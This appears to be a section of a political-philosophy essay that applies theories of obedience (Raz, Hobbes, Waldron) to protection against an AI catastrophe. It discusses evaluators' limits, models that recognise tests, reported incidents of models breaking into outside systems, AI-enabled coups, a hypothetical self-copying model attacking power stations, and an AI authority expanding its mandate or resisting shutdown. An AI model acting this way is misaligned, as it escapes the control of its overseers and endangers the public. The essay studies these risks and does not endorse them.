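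Under Raz's test, a government has different amounts of authority over different people and on different matters. He suggested that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, since she knows more about them than it does. A bad government can have authority over traffic and none over religion. This limited authority fits the colonel's case well, but it falls far short of the general duty to obey that most states claim.

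Simmons includes Raz among the philosophers who use one argument both to justify authority and to show that it is legitimate, and his comparison with a business also applies to Raz's argument. A widow might manage her savings better if she always obeyed her brother-in-law, an accountant, but that hardly gives him a right to her obedience. Raz later added the condition that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. This condition may protect the widow's freedom over her savings, but it doesn't remove the colonel's authority over the wells.

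It does not show that someone who disobeys the colonel wrongs him. If she drinks from a foul well, she has mainly made a mistake about her own reasons, but if she jumps the queue and others go thirsty, she wrongs them. In the second case, her duty is much like that of the baker who pays a gang to save the families next door, except that she also learns from the colonel's order what her neighbours need her to do.

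### Five rulers

The strongest form of de facto theory, which Saunders preached in Exeter, treats effective power as sufficient for authority. Hobbes also requires consent, but presumes that nearly everyone who lives openly under a ruler's protection has given it. Waldron's version of the natural duty requires both effective power and justice. Raz holds that power is usually necessary, and that the ruler's orders must also help people do what they already have reason to do. The table applies these four views to five kinds of ruler.

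| Ruler | De facto theory | Hobbes | Natural duty | Raz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective but unjust | Obey | Obey after submitting, with exceptions for self-preservation | No general duty to obey; help to create a just government if the cost is not too high | Obey where it helps |
| Just but without title | Obey | Obey after submitting | Obey | Obey where it helps |
| Rightful but powerless | No duty | A monarch keeps the right, but subjects may submit to someone else | No duty to obey | Usually no authority |
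| One of two capable protectors | Obey whichever controls the place | Obey the one submitted to, while it can protect | Support the one that stands out, usually by power or popularity | Follow the one whose orders help people act together |
| Cause of the danger | Obey | Obey after submitting | Depends on whether its rule is just now | Obey where it helps, counting any harm from strengthening the ruler |

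The theories differ most clearly over a ruler who is effective but unjust. Take a dictator who runs fair traffic courts and rigged political trials. Under Saunders's rule, the dictator has the same claim to obedience from a driver he fines for speeding as from a juror he orders to convict an innocent journalist. The natural duty does not bind the juror to the dictator's government, and justice forbids her to convict. The driver should still keep to the speed limit, since her neighbours' safety depends on it. Simmons makes a similar point about the Nazi government. He thinks it was justified in punishing rapists, because anyone would have been, but that this gave it no right to rule.

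Even people who have consented need not do everything such a ruler wants. Fives, in *Authority Plurality and Anarchist Scepticism*, argues that other reasons can defeat a voluntary obligation, such as one to an unjust regime. People bound to such a regime may also have to help replace it. Valentini (2021), in *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances*, notes that many philosophers rely on the second half of Rawls's duty, to further just arrangements, to say what individuals should do where institutions are unjust or missing. Rawls's limit on how much people must sacrifice matters a great deal under a dictator. It could excuse someone from joining an opposition party if she would go to prison for it, but probably not from giving money to one if she could do so safely.

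Whether the natural duty requires people to support a just ruler without title depends on what justice includes. Waldron says most people think an institution is just only if it is democratic. A general who seizes power and runs honest courts but refuses to hold elections would fail that test, so justice itself would require a kind of title. If he later holds a free election and the winner governs justly, people owe the new government their support even though it began with a coup. *The Grand Case of Conscience Stated* similarly traced Henry VII's title to a later Parliament.

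By this standard the Rump was not just, because soldiers had excluded many elected members and it held no general election. A defender of the Rump could point to Rawls's phrase about what people can reasonably expect in the circumstances, since a free election in 1650 could have brought back the king and restarted the war. A new regime can use the phrase to justify some delay in an emergency, but this defence becomes less convincing each year that the regime puts off an election.

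Nearly all these theories deny that people must obey a rightful ruler who has lost all power. But Waldron allows that personal ties of promise or loyalty might bind someone to a lost cause. A royalist who had sworn allegiance to Charles I and his heirs could therefore accept Waldron's argument, conclude that the justice of the exiled king's cause did not by itself require him to obey, and still worry about his oath.

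Waldron's examples of two protectors in one territory are Northern Ireland and Lebanon. In some Catholic districts of Northern Ireland, the IRA punished muggers, collected money and distributed welfare in competition with the British state. Waldron does not claim that any of these bodies was just, and asks only what people would owe if two rivals were both just. The considerations he suggests, power and popularity, can conflict. Suppose a foreign-backed army holds a city, but seven in ten residents prefer its rival, which could also keep order. Waldron does not rank power above popularity. Popularity seems the better guide, since people who want a government are more likely to comply without force. But it does not tell a resident whose curfew to keep tonight, and Hobbes's question about whose garrison controls the street is much more useful for that.

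The last case is a protector who caused the danger. Under a pure de facto theory, it does not matter how the danger began, and Hobbes thinks even a promise to the enemy holding the sword is binding. Waldron does not discuss the case, but his answer to the Institute also applies to Tilly's racketeer. Even if a gang divides its charges fairly among the shops on a street, justice does not require the shops to pay and does require the gang to stop.

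The verdict changes if whoever created the danger can no longer control it. Suppose a company has neglected a dam that is about to burst, and only its engineers know how to work the spillways and which roads will flood. Although the company is at fault, its engineers' knowledge of the flood is still accurate, and people downstream should follow their evacuation orders. Waldron can explain this because justice requires somebody to save these people, and Raz can explain it because the orders help them to save themselves.

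But the company's fault limits what else it can ask for. It owes the rescue as compensation for its negligence, so it cannot charge the residents or demand that they give up their right to sue. Its record also matters under Raz's test, because people have less reason to trust the judgement of a company that ignored cracks in the dam for years. If public engineers arrive who can work the spillways equally well, the company should hand over the controls and the residents should follow the engineers' orders.

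## Whether protection from an AI catastrophe could ground obedience

A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence might give people little warning, and the companies that know most about preventing one are also building the technology. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported warnings of such a catastrophe from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Days earlier, leaders of its rival OpenAI had described AI as entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted the same month that a number of researchers and industry leaders thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing its development. If they are right, anyone who could prevent the catastrophe would be protecting more people than any king ever did, but it is less clear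 that those people would owe their protector obedience.

### The argument and three possible protectors

The case for obedience can be set out in five premises:

1. Without a protector, there is a serious risk that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. This protector greatly reduces the risk.
3. Nobody else could reduce it as much.
4. The protector can do this only if people obey it.
5. People owe obedience to anyone who gives them protection that they need, that they cannot get elsewhere and that depends on their obedience.

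If all five are true, people owe this protector obedience. The protector could be a company, a government or an AI system.

| Protector | What it might do | Who might have to obey |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Build the most capable AI first and use it to find and stop dangerous systems | Other AI developers, and perhaps everyone who uses AI |
| A government | License AI models, inspect developers and order shutdowns | Developers, or everyone if ordinary people could cause the catastrophe |
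| An AI system | Watch for threats that people miss and direct the response | The governments that appoint it and, through them, their citizens |

No prominent writer seems to defend the whole argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of premises 1 and 4 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If some weapon of mass destruction turned out to be easy to make at home, he argued, only very effective policing and global governance could keep civilisation safe. He described a system that would watch everybody all the time and discussed its dangers. But Bostrom was asking how to prevent the disaster, and he did not derive a duty to obey from his answer.

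Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines the third protector, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one limited matter, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Governments keep all their other powers, can override the AI and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost thinks the strongest defence of this arrangement is that the AI would produce better results than people could, but concludes that the arrangement fails four of six tests of good government, even if the AI tries to do its job.

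Premise 5 applies the older theories to AI. It combines Hobbes's claim that the purpose of obedience is protection with Rous's claim that people must obey the power they have when they can get no other.

### The dispute of November 2026

An argument close to premise 5 appeared in the press in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others the view that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse it control. In February Amodei had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He also said that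 people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

Other AI leaders objected to the idea. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei denied holding the view. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his reply that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they built. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026)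 pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

In his reply, Amodei rejects premise 5, since he denies that security can make up for a lack of legitimacy. His public position is therefore close to his rivals', even if some of his employees think otherwise. Amodei also distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

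The distinction is clear for the drug, because doctors can test it and patients can refuse it. It is less clear for an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. If the AI rejects a laboratory's order, the laboratory cannot do its experiment, even though it did not ask for the decision. The AI has completed a task for the government but has also exercised power over the laboratory. A better test is whether people bound by the AI's decision can challenge it before someone who answers to the public.

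People who favour handing decisions over to AI often compare it to self-driving cars, and argue that people should drive less once the cars are shown to be safer. The comparison supports letting the car drive, but if a country banned human drivers, people would owe obedience to the legislature that passed the ban, not to the software. The comparison also depends on good evidence of safety. Car crashes are common enough to compare the safety of human drivers and machines, but nobody can collect similar statistics about the end of civilisation.

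### Seeing a catastrophe that does not happen

Hobbes's clothier could see whose soldiers held the town. A protector against an AI catastrophe has much less to show people, because it succeeds when no catastrophe happens, and there might have been none without its protection.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year with a useless protector or none, and 0.5 per cent with a good one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90 per cent in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, so ten safe years are only about 1.05 times as likely with a good protector as with a useless one. Someone who began by thinking the protector equally likely to be good or useless would need more than 580 safe years to be 95 per cent sure that it was good.

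This removes one of the main attractions of de facto theory. Rous thought that ordinary people could not judge titles but could see who was governing. With AI, title is usually easier to judge, because most people can find out who won the last election but very few can tell whose safety measures are working.

They therefore have to rely on somebody who inspects the protector's work, and Anthropic's recent dealings with outside evaluators show how far such inspection can go. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

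In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of these claims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

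Their finding distinguishes being safe from being protected. If people were safe in July 2026 mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm, the company's precautions contributed little to that safety, and the company could not fairly take credit for it.

METR had much more access for a second assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

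The redactions may well be justified, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger. But they leave the public relying on METR to judge evidence that the public cannot see. Full access would not solve the problem either. Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that good scores may mean only that training has taught the model to pass the tests.

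Outside evaluators can still make a difference, as a series of security failures shows. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents in which the models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth incident when it came across transcripts it had missed while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That finding depended partly on Claude, Anthropic's own AI, which reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of the search.

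Rost thinks that such checking would largely fail if the protector were an AI far more capable than people. On Raz's account, people can follow an authority they do not understand, but Rost argues that they must at least be able to judge its record. Most legislators know less about money than a central bank does, but they can see whether inflation is near its target. A superintelligent AI, however, might change events so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It might also influence the measures by which people judged it.

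This may be too pessimistic about narrow tasks. If an AI's job is to detect attacks, officials could stage two hundred harmless imitations and count how many it catches. A high score would be good evidence that the AI would catch real attacks of that kind, unless it could tell the imitations from real attacks. The score would be much weaker evidence that it would catch a threat nobody had thought to imitate.

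### When the protector makes the danger

AI companies can also be compared to Tilly's racketeer, because they build the systems they warn about. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. They include Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also complains that Anthropic dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

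Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the company needed the flexibility. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company raises standards across the industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He also pointed to safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as supporting a Californian AI law when regulation was unpopular and putting strong safeguards against biological weapons on its models.

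Whether Anthropic adds to the danger depends on what its rivals would do without it. The company may be making people safer if its rivals would build the same systems six months later with less care, or less safe if its success makes them spend more and hurry. Calvin's list also includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the comment could have been handled better. If every company believed it, each would have a reason to race for first place, and the race is part of the danger.

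Even if Amodei is right about the strategy, it gives Anthropic a reason to keep building AI but no right to command anyone, and he does not claim such a right. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) argues more generally that good performance does not authorise a company to make rules for the public. Companies can add appeals and written reasons, as Meta has done with its Oversight Board, but these improve how a company uses its power without explaining why it should have that power. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe the power is rightful, so the argument is mainly a prediction that they will resist it. Premise 5 concerns the separate question of whether they would be wrong to resist, and a company that wanted obedience would have to answer both questions.

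A government's position is different because it may already owe people this protection. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how large the risk is. They derive this duty from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty when the harm could be irreversible. If they are right, a government cannot treat protection as a favour that its citizens must repay with obedience. But it cannot restrain AI developers without making rules for them, so its duty to the public gives it a good reason to demand obedience from the developers.

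### How many people have to obey

The amount of obedience that safety requires depends mainly on how many people could cause the catastrophe. If causing it takes a data centre that costs billions of dollars, a government needs to control only a few companies. It could make them report large training runs, admit inspectors and switch off a model when told to. Most other people would have to do little beyond paying taxes to fund the inspections. If anybody could cause the catastrophe with a laptop, the government might have to inspect everyone's laptop, as in the world Bostrom described. Even then, safety would require obedience only to rules about dangerous technology, and would give the government no reason to tell people how to vote or worship.

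The US government gave a narrow order of this kind on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for voluntary early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an October article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, nevertheless described the result as a licensing system in practice.

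Anthropic had a reason to comply whether or not the order made anyone safer, because it came from an elected government that claimed the legal power to give it. If OpenAI had sent the same demand and it revealed a real danger, Anthropic should have withdrawn the models because of the danger, but it would not have owed OpenAI obedience. The government's title therefore gave Anthropic a reason to obey that protection could not. That title also gives a company grounds for complaint if officials use a power for a purpose the law does not allow, or call a scheme voluntary and then enforce it.

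A narrow mandate can also grow. Rost describes three ways this could happen to an AI authority. Legislatures may give it more powers because it has done well, it may act outside its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards, or the limits of its subject may be unclear. For example, an AI appointed to detect engineered diseases might do better with hospital records, then travel records, and then control of the borders. It could come to govern through a series of reasonable requests, without anyone having decided that it should.

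If two companies can each stop a dangerous model, neither can demand obedience on the ground that nobody else could do the job. People may still need to agree on one source of instructions, since a hospital cannot both disconnect a computer system and keep it running. This is a good reason to have a common authority, but an election could choose it as well as a company's technical lead could. A protector that has bought up all the computing power or had its rivals banned cannot fairly argue that people have no alternative.

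### What the sums show

A protector with no rivals is also dangerous in itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could help a small group seize power. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that does their work might be loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly. Tilly thought that European kings conceded real protection because they depended on people who could refuse them. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce would depend on far fewer such people.

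In an example with invented numbers, a country without a protector faces a 10 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe over the next twenty years. Company A could reduce this risk to 4 per cent if everyone obeyed it in everything. Its rival B, an elected government, could reduce it to 5 per cent. But a protector that everyone obeys might seize power permanently, which adds a risk of 8 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B, which has courts and a legislature to restrain it. Obeying A only on a few rules about dangerous AI would leave a 4.5 per cent risk of catastrophe and add a 1 per cent risk of a seizure of power.

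In the table, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, so a 10 per cent risk of one is an expected loss of 10. The last three columns give the total expected loss, each under a different assumption about how bad a permanent seizure of power would be.

| Arrangement | Risk of catastrophe | Added risk of seizure | Loss if seizure is a tenth as bad | Loss if half as bad | Loss if equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
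| No protector | 10% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Obey A in everything | 4% | 8% | 4.8 | 8 | 12 |
| Obey B in everything | 5% | 2% | 5.2 | 6 | 7 |
| Obey A on a few rules | 4.5% | 1% | 4.6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Of the two protectors, A is better at preventing the catastrophe. But obeying A in everything is worse than having no protector if a seizure of power would be more than three-quarters as bad as the catastrophe. Compared with obeying A on a few rules, obeying it in everything reduces the risk of catastrophe by a further half a percentage point but raises the risk of a seizure by seven percentage points. General obedience is therefore better than limited obedience only if a seizure would be less than about 7 per cent as bad as the catastrophe.

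If the risk without a protector were instead 40 per cent, and general obedience to A were the only alternative, it would be prudent to obey A even if a seizure of power were as bad as the catastrophe. So a defender of obedience could have a good argument in a desperate enough situation. But the public has no reliable way to find out which numbers are true, and the protector has an interest in exaggerating the danger.

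The sums also compare policies for a whole country, although most people decide only for themselves. Suppose the country has 50 million adults who contribute equally to the six-point reduction in risk that A offers. One person's refusal then raises the risk by about one in 830 million, which gives her almost no selfish reason to obey. But if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people on earth, her refusal causes nearly ten deaths on average. That is a strong moral reason to comply, and probably the best argument for obedience that the numbers support.

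However, her reason to obey comes from the people who might die, not from A. She would lose that reason if her obedience made no difference, for example if she were a retired teacher and only six companies could build dangerous AI. If we again assume equal contributions, her obedience also slightly raises the risk that A will seize power.

A could argue instead that it is unfair for her to enjoy A's protection while others bear the burden of obeying. This seems to justify charging her a share of the cost, such as a tax to pay for inspectors, if a legislature has decided how to divide it, but it does not show that A may set the tax. She cannot decline the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, just as a shopkeeper cannot decline the benefit of a patrol she never hired.

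The numbers also do not give A a right to command. If B improves its system next month and can reduce the risk to 2 per cent, people would be wise to switch to B, and they would not wrong A by doing so. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that whoever knows best should therefore be in charge.

### Leaving a protector that fails

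Hobbes let subjects find a new protector when the old one could no longer protect them. That freedom would help little in an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe itself might be the first clear sign that protection had failed. People would need to be able to leave their protector earlier, when the evidence was still uncertain.

Customers can cancel their subscriptions to a company's AI, but cancelling does not protect them if the AI also endangers people who never used it. Citizens can vote out a government if it still holds elections and obeys the results. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) note that people cannot really opt out of AI once they need it to file taxes or claim benefits. They share the old doubt about Hobbes's tacit consent, and that doubt would be even stronger if the only alternative were extinction.

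An AI protector would be the hardest to leave. The law might let a parliament switch it off, but Rost argues that this formal power is not enough if the parliament could not use it in practice. An AI clever enough to resist might still accept correction because its designers had made it do so, or because it saw that people's trust helped it to govern. Rost leaves the second possibility open, but in that case people would be free to leave only for as long as the AI let them. Leaving might also be hard because, after the AI had run the country's defences for ten years, nobody else knew how to run them.

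### Obedience in an emergency

The case for obedience is strongest when there is no time to choose a protector. Suppose an AI model has copied itself into forty data centres owned by different companies and is attacking power stations. A response team works out that all forty must disconnect at 3 a.m., because the model could copy itself back from any that stayed online. The team cannot show its evidence to everyone in time, and one operator thinks 3.30 would be better.

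Like a sailor on Rous's ship, she ought to obey the order and disconnect at three, even though she would have chosen differently. If she waits until 3.30, she ruins the plan for everybody, even if her own plan was better. She had no reason to prefer three o'clock until the team chose it, so the order changed what she ought to do. The natural duty to help establish justice and Raz's account of authority can both explain this. Her reason to obey would be almost as strong if the team worked for a company, or if an AI had made the plan, as long as the operators had good grounds to trust it and to expect the others to follow.

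A defender could add that AI may cause many such emergencies, some of them too fast for any discussion. It would then make sense for a country to decide in advance who gives the orders and to practise obeying them. This is a good argument for emergency powers. But a law that names the response team gives it a legal title, so people would no longer be obeying it only because it protected them.

The main objection is that somebody planning a coup could send the same message. The operator may not be able to tell at 2.45 in the morning whether the emergency is real, but she can consider what she is being told to do. Disconnecting a data centre is usually reversible, though it may do serious harm if a hospital depends on it. Giving the team permanent control is much harder to reverse, and there is no need to do it by three o'clock. She therefore has much more reason to obey an order to disconnect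 than an order to hand over control.

The Roman republic had a similar safeguard. In an emergency it could appoint a dictator for up to six months, with a mandate to preserve the constitution but not to change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Rost notes that such men lived among people who expected them to step down and could make them suffer if they did not, and that emergency powers tend to expand when these pressures weaken. A response team with its own AI workforce might feel those pressures much less.

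The operator's duty lasts as long as the emergency. Once the model is gone, she can reconnect her machines, ask to see the evidence and claim compensation for the night's losses. If the team asks to keep her passwords in case of another emergency, she may refuse.
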